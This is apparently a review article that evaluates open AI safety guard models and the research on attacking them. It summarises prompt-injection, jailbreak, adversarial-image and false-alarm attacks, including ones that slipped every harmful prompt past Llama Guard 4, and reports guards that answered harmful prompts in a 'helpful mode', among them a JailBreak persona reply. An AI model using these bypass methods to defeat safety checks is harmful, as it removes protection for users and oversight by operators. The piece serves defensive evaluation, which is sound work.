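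Cisco, the network equipment company, later tested both guards and both base models with prompt injections and jailbreaks, without using the models' weights. *How safe are gpt-oss-safeguard models* reports that the guards were not consistently more secure than the base models and that size mattered more. This fits OpenAI's jailbreak results, in which only the smaller guard did worse than its base model.

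OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published in August 2025, tested what a malicious user could achieve with the weights of gpt-oss, the guards' base models, by training them to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI did not repeat this test on the guards. It applied the earlier results to them because it had trained them on no additional data in either field. This reasoning is sound for dangerous knowledge. Someone who wants a dangerous model can also start from gpt-oss itself, which is just as easy to download.

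The chat tests are therefore fairly reassuring about misuse, since the guards offer a malicious user little that the base models don't. The self-harm results are less reassuring for someone who innocently picks a guard as a chatbot for vulnerable people. An operator could not have learned either of these things from IBM's warning.

### Internal use and hostile text

OpenAI argues that resistance to jailbreaks matters less for the guards than for a chatbot because "the recommended use cases are internal only". It makes a similar argument about the instruction hierarchy. The argument holds for harmful text that the guards generate, since users never see it.

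It doesn't work for wrong verdicts, because outsiders write much of the guard's input. OpenAI recommends the guards for labelling posts in real-time pipelines, and its model card mentions filtering the inputs and outputs of language models. Groq, a company that hosts the model, includes a sample policy for detecting prompt injection on its page *gpt-oss-safeguard-20b*. An operator who adopts that policy will deliberately send the guard hostile text, along with any instructions hidden in it.

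OpenAI's user guide doesn't discuss this risk, and one of its templates could make it worse. The guide says to put the content in the user message, but its policy template ends with a slot for the content. An operator who filled in that slot would put an outsider's text in the system message, which has the highest rank.

An operator might still expect the prescribed mode's role separation and structured outputs to help. Role separation puts the policy in a higher-ranking message than the content, so the guard should ignore any instruction in the content that contradicts the policy. Structured outputs limit the answer to a fixed form, so even a successful attacker can't make the guard write anything outside it.

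OpenAI's scores suggest that role separation protects the guards only weakly. With the ban in the system message, where the operator's policy belongs, the smaller guard still output the forbidden phrase in 36% of tests. These were chat tests, however, and OpenAI did not measure attacks on the guards while they were classifying content under a policy, the use it recommends.

Kanwat (2026), in *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text*, tested attacks on gpt-oss-safeguard-20b. The attacker could write only the content being judged and saw neither the weights nor any scores. The harmful request had to stay in the text, unaltered and readable. Without an attack, the guard flagged 113 of 200 harmful texts and wrongly flagged 12% of harmless ones. An attack chosen before the test got 71.7% of the flagged texts through as safe. At that rate, the guard would catch about 32 of the original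 200. The most successful of the 52 types of attack, which Kanwat could identify only afterwards, got all the flagged texts through.

Plain instructions to the guard succeeded at most 6.2% of the time. Role separation may partly explain this, although most of the other guards in the study, which lack it, resisted plain instructions about as well. The successful attacks led the guard to judge a harmless passage supplied by the attacker instead of the harmful request. When that passage was itself harmful, at most 9.4% of the texts got through, which supports this explanation. Ranking instructions doesn't address the problem, because the guard can follow the operator's policy perfectly and still apply it to the wrong text.

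A fixed output doesn't prevent this either, because the attacker only needs a valid "0". It could, however, remove doubt about which verdict counts. Kanwat's policy asked for 0 or 1, but the guard sometimes returned several verdicts for one text. Kanwat counted the text as flagged if any of them was a 1. If an operator's software read only the last verdict, two types of attack that had succeeded about 3% of the time would succeed about 90% of the time. Software that accepts only outputs with exactly one verdict and sends the rest to a human reviewer would avoid this mistake.

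Newer guards still separate the policy from the content. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a family of models that also take the policy in the system message and receive the content in a region marked as untrusted. Kanwat didn't test them, so it is unknown whether the marking helps. Training may be more promising. Kanwat retrained a different guard, Mistral's Shieldstral, to score a text at least as high as its most harmful part, and the attacks' success rate fell from 75% to around 1%. But an attacker who could see the retrained guard's scores still beat it on 47 of 50 texts.

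The guard also has mixed results as an injection detector, the use in Groq's sample policy. *Important: You should give me full credits!* (2026), a study of students' attempts to trick automatic graders, includes a detector called OSS-20B-Guard, probably the smaller safeguard model. It caught at least 91% of attacks that used DAN, a well-known jailbreak, but under 5% of those that another language model had refined through repeated attempts.

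There is also a gap in the evidence for languages other than English. OpenAI found that the guards matched their base models on exam questions in 14 languages, but this was again a chat test, which gives little evidence of how well they apply a policy to a post in Swahili. ROOST's *Open collaboration in action inside the open safeguard hackathon* reports that participants have started to examine how the guards handle policies in other languages. ROOST, which develops open tools for online safety, helped OpenAI test the guards and write the user guide.

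Operators can't solve these problems by upgrading to a newer model. OpenAI still listed only the two original safeguard models on Hugging Face in April 2026, and no successor has appeared since. Kanwat reported the attack to OpenAI and the makers of the other guards in October 2026 but had received no response when the paper came out. Kanwat advises operators never to act on a guard's verdict alone.

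## Guard models that answered requests instead of classifying them

OpenAI deliberately ran its guard models as chatbots. In a test Young published in November 2025, two models meant to classify users' messages, IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B and NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B, sometimes answered them instead. IBM may have meant this behavior when it warned of harmful outputs.

### Ten guards and 1,445 prompts

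Young tested ten models that anyone can download, from Meta, Google, IBM, NVIDIA, Alibaba and the research institute Allen AI, on the same 1,445 English prompts. About 1,300 came from public sources: 100 harmful requests from the benchmark JailbreakBench, 700 jailbreak prompts from collections by TrustAIRLab and jackhhao, and roughly 500 harmless questions, such as how to plan a child's birthday party. Young wrote the other 145, most of which justify a doubtful request with a plausible pretext, such as a thesis on ransomware or a company's security test.

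Each model received every prompt once, with almost no randomness in its output. Young wrote the system prompts and cut replies off after 128 tokens, roughly 100 words. A program then looked for a verdict in each reply. Young apparently counted replies without a verdict as errors, since the reported error rates are higher than the share of harmful prompts that the models passed as safe.

The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts:

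| Guard model | All prompts | Harmless | Harmful | Public | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.3 | 91.2 | 82.0 | 91.0 | 33.8 |
| WildGuard-7B | 82.8 | 91.8 | 78.0 | 87.1 | 41.5 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 81.0 | 88.0 | 77.1 | 84.8 | 46.9 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 62.4 | 94.3 | 44.9 | 66.2 | 27.6 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 60.7 | 89.8 | 44.8 | 64.8 | 24.1 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 59.9 | 64.1 | 57.6 | 60.9 | 51.0 |
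| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 55.5 | 65.7 | 49.9 | 56.2 | 49.7 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 54.7 | 95.9 | 32.2 | 57.5 | 29.7 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 48.4 | 97.3 | 21.8 | 51.1 | 24.8 |
| LlamaGuard-7B (community copy) | 38.0 | 99.4 | 4.5 | – | – |

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B came first overall, but it was wrong about two thirds of the new prompts.

### Helpful mode

Young calls the chatbot behaviour "helpful mode". It occurred in 13.6% of Nemotron's replies (about 197) and 11.1% of those from the smaller Granite model (about 160). In one example, a user claims to be a VIP customer with unlimited returns, and Nemotron responds as a shop assistant would, with a request for the order number. In another, a user wants a sample of fake news for a journalism class, and Granite generates an article in which scientists confirm that coffee causes immortality. In a third, the prompt tells Nemotron to become an unrestricted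 model named JailBreak, and Nemotron responds that it has no moral principles.

These examples are fairly mild. Young reports worse ones, including scripts for manipulating people, but doesn't print them. A program classified replies as helpful mode if they were long and conversational, and Young checked only a sample by hand. The two rates therefore measure how often the guards gave such replies, and nobody knows how many of those were harmful. The replies were limited to 128 tokens, so they can't have contained much detail.

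Young argues that a guard answering a harmful request is worse than a false negative because the guard adds harmful text of its own. But users rarely see a guard's output, so the damage usually depends on what the operator's software does when it finds no verdict. If the software blocks a message only when it finds the word "unsafe", a reply without that word lets the message through, and the result is an ordinary false negative.

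Mozilla.ai's wrappers for *Qwen3Guard* and *Nemotron Content Safety*, a smaller NVIDIA guard, prevent this by treating an unreadable reply as unsafe. But they also store the whole reply as an "explanation", so an operator who displays explanations could still show it to users. The sample code for IBM's *Granite Guardian 3.2 5B* has the same "Failed" label as the code for version 3.0, so an operator who used it would have noticed helpful mode from the repeated failures.

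### Why a classifier might start chatting

Young hypothesises that the base model's chat behaviour survives the classifier training and that some prompts bring it back. Nemotron's design makes this plausible. NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3* (2025) describes a rank-8 LoRA adapter that changes two matrices in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a Meta chat model. Given the base model's dimensions, NVIDIA trained about 3.4 million parameters, or 0.04% of the total, and left the rest unchanged. This evidence is only suggestive, because a small adapter can still change behaviour a great deal.

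IBM made the smaller Granite model by removing about 30% of Granite Guardian 3.1 8B's parameters in stages, then retraining it on the original guard data to recover lost performance. The Granite family also descends from a chat model. Perhaps removing parameters made the model less likely to answer only yes or no, since Young reports no helpful mode in the full-sized Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B.

But starting from a chat model can't be the whole explanation. Qwen3Guard was also built from a chat model, according to Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), and Young reports no helpful mode in it either. Alibaba trained it on more than 1.19 million examples, which may have been enough to suppress the chat behaviour.

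The simplest test of the hypothesis is to rerun the prompts that produced chatty replies, this time using each developer's official template. If the replies disappear, the surviving chat behaviour matters only to operators who use the wrong format.

Nemotron allows a more direct test. Its correction is the difference between the guard and a public chat model, so researchers can gradually scale it down to zero. If Young is right, helpful replies should become more common as the correction shrinks, and their content should resemble what Llama 3.1 writes for the same prompts. Researchers could also train two guards on identical data, one from a chat model and one from a raw pretrained model, and count the helpful replies from each.

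### Whether the guards were in their prescribed mode

Because Young wrote the system prompts, some of the models may have run outside their prescribed mode. NVIDIA's official prompt presents the whole conversation as part of a single task. It opens with an instruction to check for unsafe content, lists 23 categories, quotes the conversation between two markers, and ends with an instruction to return only structured data. The user's words are therefore never the only text in the user turn. If Young put the instruction in the system prompt and only the user's words in the user turn, Nemotron received input much closer to an ordinary chat.

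The effect of Young's instruction on Granite depends on the software. IBM's code inserts the official template automatically, so the instruction may have been added to it. In IBM's Ollama version, the system prompt selects a risk, such as "violence", so a long instruction there would have no defined meaning.

A later benchmark suggests that something went wrong with Nemotron in particular. Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, ran 14 guards on 79,331 texts. Five of the models, or close relatives, also appear in Young's test:

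| Guard model | Harmful prompts caught, Young | Harmful texts caught, Harsh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 82.0% (8B) | 84.0% (4B) |
| WildGuard 7B | 78.0% | 73.8% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 77.1% | 68.8% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 44.9% | 45.5% |
| Nemotron 8B | 44.8% | 77.3% |

The texts were different, so the close agreement in the first four rows is partly luck. But Nemotron's difference of more than 32 points still stands out. Harsh and colleagues read its verdict from the structured data that NVIDIA specifies, which suggests that they used the official prompt.

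Differences in policy may explain some of the gap. Most of Young's harmful public prompts were jailbreak attempts, and some, like the JailBreak persona, order the model to drop its rules without requesting anything specific. Qwen3Guard has a category for jailbreak attempts, but NVIDIA's 23 categories don't include one, so "safe" could be the correct label for such a prompt under NVIDIA's policy.

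Harsh and colleagues removed "error" outputs before scoring, so their benchmark could have hidden every case of helpful mode. It hid none in the HarmBench part of the test, where Nemotron caught 99.03% of 103 harmful requests. That is 102 out of 103, so Nemotron must have returned a verdict every time. But these were plain requests, without the role-play that seems to have triggered helpful mode in several of Young's examples.

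The smaller Granite model also seems to have had trouble with the format. Young reports that it passed 12.5% of harmful prompts as safe and correctly flagged 49.9%. The remaining 38% or so, about 350 replies, probably had no readable verdict. That is more than twice as many as helpful mode accounts for. IBM reports an average F1 of 0.784 for the model on its own harm benchmarks, and IBM Research reports that it came third on GuardBench. The model's 55.5% accuracy in Young's test probably reflects the procedure as much as the model.

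This kind of mistake is easy to make. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe one in *Unread or Unenforced?*, from their own work with two guards. One guard writes two line breaks before its verdict. When the researchers read the probabilities one position too early, that guard appeared to block nothing, although it blocks almost everything. They now report the sum of the two verdict words' probabilities for every run, the same check that exposes misleading scores from Granite Guardian. For Young's two models, this sum would show whether they were about to give a verdict at all.

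Some evidence from another task also suggests that the wrong format produces this kind of reply. In *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026), language models had to sort security threats into fixed classes. Invalid outputs were more common without the model's chat template and among smaller models. Some of these outputs explained the classes in general terms without choosing one.

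### Seven templates

Young also tested directly how much the template matters. Five of the guards ran all 1,445 prompts under seven templates: five in the style of the guards' own developers, one in the style of Meta's Prompt Guard, and a minimal generic one. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Guard model | Own template | Best of seven | Worst of seven | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 85.8 | 86.8 | 85.8 | 1.0 |
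| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 81.1 | 82.3 | 81.1 | 1.2 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.2 | 62.4 | 59.1 | 3.3 |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 60.4 | 61.1 | 54.3 | 6.8 |
| ShieldGemma-2B | 63.2 | 69.3 | 48.6 | 20.7 |

No guard did best with its own template. The two most accurate guards did worst with theirs, although the margins were small enough to be noise. ShieldGemma-2B did best with the Prompt Guard template and worst with the generic one. Young concludes that good safety training makes a model understand harm rather than match the structure of a prompt, so better guards depend less on the template.

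The top two rows may have a less flattering explanation. Qwen, the Alibaba team behind Qwen3Guard, optimised the model's chat template for safety classification, and according to Mozilla.ai's documentation, this template already contains the classifier's instruction. IBM's software also supplies the instruction for Granite Guardian 3.3. If Young left these built-in templates switched on, the official instruction was present in all seven runs, and the swap only added different text around it. NVIDIA has the caller write the instruction for Nemotron, whose accuracy varied much more.

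Even so, a range of 20.7 points is not unusual for a language model, and most of the guards in Young's test were stable compared with the models in other studies. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested general chat models as moderators. Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged 97% of the harmless prompts in one benchmark, but only 33% after the researchers swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag". With Gemma-2-9B on another benchmark, the same swap cut false alarms from 26% to 4% but raised misses from 6% to 46%. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites an older Llama model whose accuracy varied by up to 76 points with subtle formatting changes. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) found that templates affected the models' output scores more than the questions did.

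The results are evidence against a strong reading of IBM's rule, that any template other than the official one ruins the verdict. They provide little evidence about the danger IBM warns of. All seven templates include a request for a safety verdict, so none reproduces the worst mistake, which is to send the user's message with no task at all. Accuracy also doesn't measure what a guard outputs when it fails. Operators still have a good reason to use the official template, since the developer's published error rates apply only to that format.

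Nemotron's results are the best evidence that using the wrong template doesn't explain helpful mode. Depending on the template, 13% to 21% of its replies contained no readable verdict, so the problem apparently persisted even with NVIDIA's own wording. This evidence is much weaker if Young didn't also put the conversation inside the task, as NVIDIA's format requires.

### The fall on new prompts

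Young gives both scores for nine guards. Eight of them scored about 10 to 57 points lower on the new prompts than on the public ones, and the ninth, the smaller Granite model, scored 6.5 points lower. Young considers this consistent with training data contamination, where the test questions or close copies of them are in a model's training data. The comparison has several weaknesses.

If the counts for the public sources are right, about 500 of the 1,300 public prompts were harmless, compared with only about 10 of the 145 new ones. A guard that rarely flags anything gets nearly all the harmless prompts right, which raises its public score. Among harmful prompts, assuming that each guard passes harmless ones at its usual rate, Llama Guard 3 8B caught about 22% of the public ones and 19% of the new ones, so its drop shrinks from 26 points to about 3. ShieldGemma-9B's drop shrinks from 28 points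 to about 9, while Qwen3Guard's grows slightly, to about 61. These estimates are rough because the rows of Young's dataset don't add up to the stated total. The groups in the error analysis come to 1,415 prompts, 30 short.

Some of the labels are also debatable. In one of the new prompts, a customer asks for a refund after the deadline because a grandmother has died. In another, a user asks which household chemicals people should never mix. Young labels such prompts as attacks, and so counts it as an error when a guard classifies them as safe. The first might be a problem for a shop's chatbot, but it violates none of the content policies these guards enforce. The second is a sensible safety question.

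One of the more convincing new prompts claims to come from a penetration testing team, which companies hire to break into their own systems, and asks for the most effective ways around two-step login. Across all ten guards, the error rate on requests with this kind of corporate framing was 96.8%, and the best guard caught only a quarter of them. There were only 28 of these prompts, and Young admits favouring styles that seemed likely to succeed. Even so, Qwen3Guard's fall is too large to dismiss.

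But a large fall doesn't prove contamination, as Young concedes, because the new prompts were also harder. To separate contamination from difficulty, someone would have to write fresh prompts that are as blunt as those in JailbreakBench. A guard that caught the old ones and missed the fresh ones would probably have memorised the benchmark. Checking the training data would be simpler, but *Safety Reconstructed* points out that some guards' developers haven't published theirs.

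A detector can appear to have memorised one benchmark because it was tested on another that falls outside its intended use. *GuardNet* (2026) reports that protectai-v2, a small detector, scored an F1 of 1.000 on a benchmark that overlaps with public data and 0.000 on 200 prompts from JailbreakBench. *GuardNet* treats this as a complete failure to generalise. But JailbreakBench contains plain harmful requests, and if the detector's job is to spot manipulation, it has little reason to flag them. *GuardNet* also uses JailbreakBench as its unseen test, while Young includes it in the familiar one, because whether a benchmark is new depends on the model and its training date.

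The harmless prompts may also make the guards look more accurate than they are. Young's examples are questions about birthday parties, meal plans and slow internet connections, and Qwen3Guard passed 91.2% of them. When Mozilla.ai tested Qwen3Guard, probably in its smallest version, on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, the model wrongly flagged 81%.

### What the larger benchmark measures

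The benchmark by Harsh and colleagues has 79,331 texts, about 55 times as many as Young's, but unlike Young's, it ranks guards largely by how well they agree with an older moderation tool about rude or hostile language. About 73% of its harmful texts and all of its safe ones come from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web. Harsh and colleagues counted an opening as unsafe if the older tool, the Perspective API, gave it a toxicity score above 0.5.

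This explains why OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b came 13th out of 14, catching 24.9% of the harmful texts, and Meta's Llama Guard 4 came 12th, catching 33.3%. They caught 80.6% and 92.2% of HarmBench's direct requests, respectively, but only 20.2% and 22.0% of the web texts. Harsh and colleagues conclude that such models are dangerously reluctant to flag content. But the HarmBench figures are more relevant for an operator who wants to stop requests for dangerous instructions.

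The guards are also ranked by recall, the share of harmful texts caught, so a guard that flagged every text would rank first. Qwen Guard, which did rank first, flagged about 46% of the safe texts.

Qwen3Guard can return "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", and its first place also depends on Harsh and colleagues' decision to count "controversial" as unsafe. Counting it as safe would have cut recall from 84.0% to 46.8% and moved the model to tenth. Young doesn't explain how the earlier test counted the third label, so Qwen3Guard's first place there may depend on the same decision. Alibaba reports results for both options, but its headline averages use whichever scored better on each benchmark, whereas an operator has to choose one before knowing which messages will arrive.

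### No replication so far

Nobody appears to have rerun Young's test. Young withheld the detailed attack templates to prevent misuse, so other researchers can't exactly repeat the part that used new prompts. They can still investigate helpful mode, because the models and most of the prompts are public.

Repeating Young's procedure unchanged would only confirm Young's numbers. *EvalSafetyGap* distinguishes this from changing the wording, settings or conversation history, which tests whether a finding depends on the procedure. For helpful mode, a more useful experiment would run each guard in its documented format, with sampling turned off, and have a person read every long reply. Young's rates imply about 360 such replies, which one person could read in a day or two.

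## Adversarial attacks on Meta's Llama Guard and Prompt Guard

Young gave every guard the same prompts and didn't tailor them to any one model. Other researchers have built inputs specifically to defeat Meta's guards, which are convenient targets because anyone who accepts Meta's licence can download the weights. In October 2026, one such attack got all 50 harmful prompts in a test past Llama Guard 4, the newest Llama Guard.

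### Meta's declared limits

Llama Guard looks for harmful content, while Prompt Guard only looks for attempts to manipulate the main model. Meta documents different limits for each:

| Model | Accepted input | Languages | Outside its scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Text | English and seven others | Images |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | Text with one image | English | Images alone, text alone |
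| Llama Guard 4 12B | Text, with or without images | English and seven others for text, English with images | Images alone |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | Text, 512 tokens at a time | Tested in eight | Harmful requests that don't try to override instructions |

Meta's *Llama Guard 3-11B-vision Model Card* rules out using the model to judge images alone. This is reasonable for a guard that checks conversations, because a question about where to buy something can be harmless or harmful depending on what the picture shows. According to Meta's documentation, the model also doesn't support AI-generated images. Operators can hardly follow this limit, since users upload whatever they like and may not know where a picture came from.

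Judging some content requires facts that a guard model may not have. Meta's *Llama-Guard-3-8B* model card lists defamation, intellectual property and elections as examples. A guard can't tell from a message alone whether a polling station closes at eight. The vision model nevertheless had F1 scores above 0.95 for elections and defamation in Meta's internal test, perhaps because the test's false statements were obvious.

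Even without an attack, Llama Guard 4 misses many harmful answers. According to Meta's *Llama Guard 4 Model Card*, it caught 69% of them in English, 43% in the seven other languages, and 41% when the prompt included a single image. It wrongly flagged 3% to 11% of harmless answers.

Meta warns on all three Llama Guard cards that adversarial attacks could "bypass or alter" the model's intended use. On the Llama Guard 4 card, Meta refers operators to Prompt Guard 2 for detecting prompt attacks. But the *Llama Prompt Guard 2 Model Card* warns that adversaries may develop attacks to bypass that model too.

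### Why a classifier can be attacked

Llama Guard 3's score is the probability that its answer begins with "unsafe". The model computes this probability with smooth functions, so a tiny change in the numbers that represent the input usually causes a tiny change in the score. Anyone with the weights can calculate which changes would lower the score.

Images are the easier case because they already consist of numbers. Llama Guard 3 Vision reads an image as four tiles of 560 by 560 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, about 3.8 million values in all. Suppose that changing one value by a single step on its 0-to-255 scale moves the score by one ten-millionth. If an attacker moves every value one step in whichever direction lowers the score, the effects add up to about 0.38. A score of 0.80 would fall to 0.42, below a threshold of 0.5, and the picture would look the same. In a real model,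 the effect of each value shifts as the image changes, so the attacker has to keep recalculating.

Text is harder to attack because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount. The attacker has to swap whole tokens and test the results, using the model's weights to guess which swaps are promising. This search often adds a string of gibberish to the end of a readable message. Such strings rarely appear in a guard's training data, so its accuracy on ordinary text is a poor predictor of how it will handle them.

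Researchers classify attacks partly by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the target's weights. In a transfer attack, the attacker develops the input on one model and then tries it on another, often because the second model's weights are secret. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs the input to get past the defence in use. An attack can be white-box without being adaptive. For example, someone might use a chatbot's weights to build a jailbreak without knowing that a guard model will screen the message first.

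### Meta's tests of Llama Guard 3 Vision

Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, ran two white-box attacks on their own guard at Meta. The attacker had the guard's weights and also knew the harmful answer that the guard would judge. One attack altered the images in 100 harmful conversations, and the other added text to 100 harmful conversations without images. The table gives the percentage of harmful content that the guard passed as safe:

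| What the guard judged | What the attacker changed | No attack | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Image, slightly | 21 | 70 |
| Prompt | Image, without limit | 21 | 82 |
| Prompt | Text of the prompt | 4 | 72 |
| Response | Image, slightly | 6 | 22 |
| Response | Image, without limit | 6 | 27 |
| Response | Text of the prompt | 16 | 30 |
| Response | Text of the response | 16 | 75 |

Changing each colour value in an image by at most 8 steps out of 255, or about 3%, raised the miss rate for prompts from 21% to 70%.

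Judging responses proved more robust than judging prompts, mainly because the attacker doesn't write the responses. Llama Guard also receives the user's message as context, but its verdict depends mostly on the response, so the attacker can influence it only indirectly. Llama Guard is no better at resisting hostile text in a response than in a prompt. When Chi and colleagues let the attacker add text to the response, 75% of the harmful conversations passed. In practice, an attacker would have to make the main model write out a prepared string, usually without seeing the response that the string has to disguise.

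Chi and colleagues therefore recommend checking both prompts and responses. They also suggest a perplexity filter, which rejects improbable text such as gibberish, though they expect more sophisticated attacks to get around it. They consider complete robustness impossible at present.

They describe their results as a reasonable upper bound on the risk in practice, because real attackers usually know less. This is fair about attackers' knowledge, but each attack ran for at most 100 steps, and a longer or better search might succeed more often. The text attacks also used the guard outside its declared scope, since those conversations had no images. Chi and colleagues trained it partly on text-only examples, though, so the results are probably still informative.

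### What changed in Prompt Guard 2

The first Prompt Guard, released in 2024, was vulnerable to altered spacing, which breaks familiar words into unfamiliar tokens. To resist this, Meta changed how version 2, released in 2025, splits text. It also added a training penalty to reduce false alarms on unfamiliar harmless prompts, and dropped an "injection" label it found too broad to be useful. In *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, Meta tells developers to move to the new version. Unlike Llama Guard, Prompt Guard needs no template and can't write text.

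On Meta's private benchmark, Prompt Guard 1 caught 21.2% of attacks at a 1% false-positive rate, and the larger Prompt Guard 2 model caught 97.5%. Meta credits the new training method for most of this improvement. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on AI agents, Prompt Guard 1 prevented 67.6% of attacks and the larger Prompt Guard 2 model prevented 81.2%, with each allowed to reduce the agent's usefulness by 3%. Meta doesn't describe any of these attacks as designed against Prompt Guard 2, so the results don't show how well it resists the adaptive attacks Meta warns about.

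Meta argues in the model card for *Prompt Guard 86M*, the first version, that an imperfect detector is still worth using because less motivated attackers fall back on well-known tricks. This is a good argument for a public chatbot where many users casually try jailbreaks they found online, but it is much weaker where a single determined attacker could do serious damage.

### The adaptive test of October 2026

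In *Safeguarding LLMs via Model-Agnostic Latent Safety Signals from Dark Knowledge*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker full knowledge of each defence to compare existing guards with LADE, a defence they had developed.

LADE screens requests using the main model's own token probabilities, without a separate guard model. It takes 500 of the probabilities that the model assigns to possible first tokens of its answer, compares them with the patterns that known harmful requests produce, and blocks the request if they are similar. In a safety-trained model, these probabilities often reveal a harmful request even when the most likely first word isn't a refusal.

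Lee and colleagues started from an existing attack that adds a short string to a harmful request so that the main model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, begins to comply. They gave the search a second goal, which was to lower the guard's harm score or, for LADE, to make the request look unlike the known harmful ones. The attacker could read the weights of the main model and the guard, and knew every component of LADE. Each defence faced 50 prompts and the same number of search steps. The table gives the percentage of prompts caught:

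| Defence | Ordinary attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 61.3 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 91.7 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 100 | 2 |
| WildGuard 7B | 99.7 | 22 |
| LADE | 100 | 48 |

The two columns probably cover different prompts, because 61.3%, 91.7% and 99.7% can't be scores on 50 prompts. They fit a total of 300, which is how many ordinary attacks Lee and colleagues built, with 50 against each of six chatbots. The drops are so large that a difference in prompts would hardly matter.

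The result for Llama Guard 4 is strong evidence that an attacker with the weights can usually get a harmful prompt past it. Because the test used 50 prompts, the true detection rate could still be a few per cent. A guard that detected 6% of such prompts would miss all 50 about one time in twenty.

But the test doesn't show that a whole system would fail as badly. The guards judged only prompts, and Chi and colleagues' results suggest that Llama Guard would have done better at judging responses. Lee and colleagues also attacked one guard at a time. If an operator ran Llama Guard 4 and Prompt Guard 2 together, the same string would have to get past both guards and the main model, which is presumably harder. The table counts only whether a defence flagged the prompt, and the main model may have refused some that got through.

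Prompt Guard 2's zero is less meaningful than Llama Guard 4's because part of the task was outside its scope. Meta trained it to flag explicit attempts to override instructions, whether or not the request is harmful. A harmful request followed by a string of gibberish contains no such attempt. In Lee and colleagues' other tests, Prompt Guard 2 caught only 9% of the plainly harmful requests in the StrongReject benchmark, even with no attack applied.

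LADE's advantage may come from checking the main model's own probabilities for signs of a harmful request. An attacker has to hide those signs while making the same model comply, and these goals conflict. With a separate guard, the attacker can find a string that works against the guard and the main model fairly independently.

Still, LADE's score of 24 out of 50 depends on the strength of the attack. When Lee and colleagues used a stronger attack in a follow-up experiment, LADE caught only 12 of 50, about the same as WildGuard's 11 against the weaker one. Adding examples of successful attacks to LADE's reference set brought its score against the stronger attack back to 24, but also raised the share of harmless requests it flagged from 2.2% to 5.4%. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that LADE isn't fully robust and that testing a single type of white-box attack can't establish how it would do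 against others.

### Attacks that make guards flag harmless requests

An attacker can also try to cause false positives. Chi and colleagues mentioned this possibility in a footnote but wrote that it did not "seem to be a useful goal". A month earlier, *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) had described how an attacker could use false positives to block other people's legitimate requests, denying them the service.

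*The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, August 2026) applied the idea to images. In its scenario, a company wants to disrupt a competitor's image-editing service. The company alters harmless photos of pets or landscapes almost invisibly and posts them on public websites. When people download the photos and upload them to the service, the guard flags their requests as unsafe.

The attacker needs the guard's weights but doesn't know what users will write. An attacker can alter a photo until the guard flags it alongside a few sample requests, but the altered photo works less well with other requests. Shi and colleagues therefore altered each photo so that the guard's internal representation of it resembled those of many unsafe images, and used sample requests only as an additional check. In one experiment, the success rate was 38% with one unsafe image as the reference and 85% with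 100.

They tested Llama Guard 3 Vision and three other guards on ordinary photos, which the guards almost never flagged before the attack. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which a guard flagged photos from one of the two collections. A small change is at most 8 steps out of 255 per colour value, and a larger one is at most 16:

| Guard | Sample requests, larger change | New requests, larger change | New requests, small change |
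|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 98.9 | 82.8 | 78.4 |
| LLaVA-Guard | 98.2 | 79.2 | 77.5 |
| Qwen-Guard | 97.1 | 85.9 | 80.6 |
| ShieldVLM | 95.3 | 75.6 | 70.4 |

The new requests were realistic, such as asking for an edit or a caption, and the attacker had not used them to build the images. Results on the second collection were similar. Shi and colleagues could also choose the violation, getting Llama Guard 3 Vision to label harmless photos as violent crime in 80.6% of attempts and as sex-related crime in 79.8%. This could be worse for users than a blocked request if a service suspends accounts for such content.

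Common image processing helped only a little. When the attack made small changes to the image, JPEG compression reduced its success rate on Llama Guard 3 Vision from 78.4% to 71.2%, and smoothing reduced it to 61.4%. The attack also worked in at least 75% of cases when the guard received the image with no text. Meta rules out that use, so this result matters little to an operator who follows the documentation.

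Shi and colleagues did not attack a live service. A real attacker would have to get many users to pick the altered photos, and each user could avoid the problem by choosing another photo. The damage would probably be greater if an altered photo became popular, or if the attacker targeted a widely used dataset.

Running two checks, as Meta recommends, doesn't protect against an attack that triggers false alarms, and could make it easier. Harmful content has to pass both checks to reach a user, but a false alarm from either one is enough to block a legitimate request.

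An attacker can also deny service without causing a wrong verdict. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted text that trapped guards in long chains of reasoning, which made AI agents up to 148 times slower. Meta's guards should be much less exposed to this because they give a short verdict without reasoning first.

### Whether secret weights protect hosted guards

Most of these results come from white-box attacks, so they may overstate the risk to commercial moderation services, whose weights outsiders can't read. Shi and colleagues' results support this objection, because images they built against one guard fooled the other three only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time. They attribute this to the guards' different vision encoders, which turn images into numbers a language model can process. They present the low transfer rate as an advantage for the attacker, whose own guard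 would not react to the images, but it also means that the attack needs the target guard's weights.

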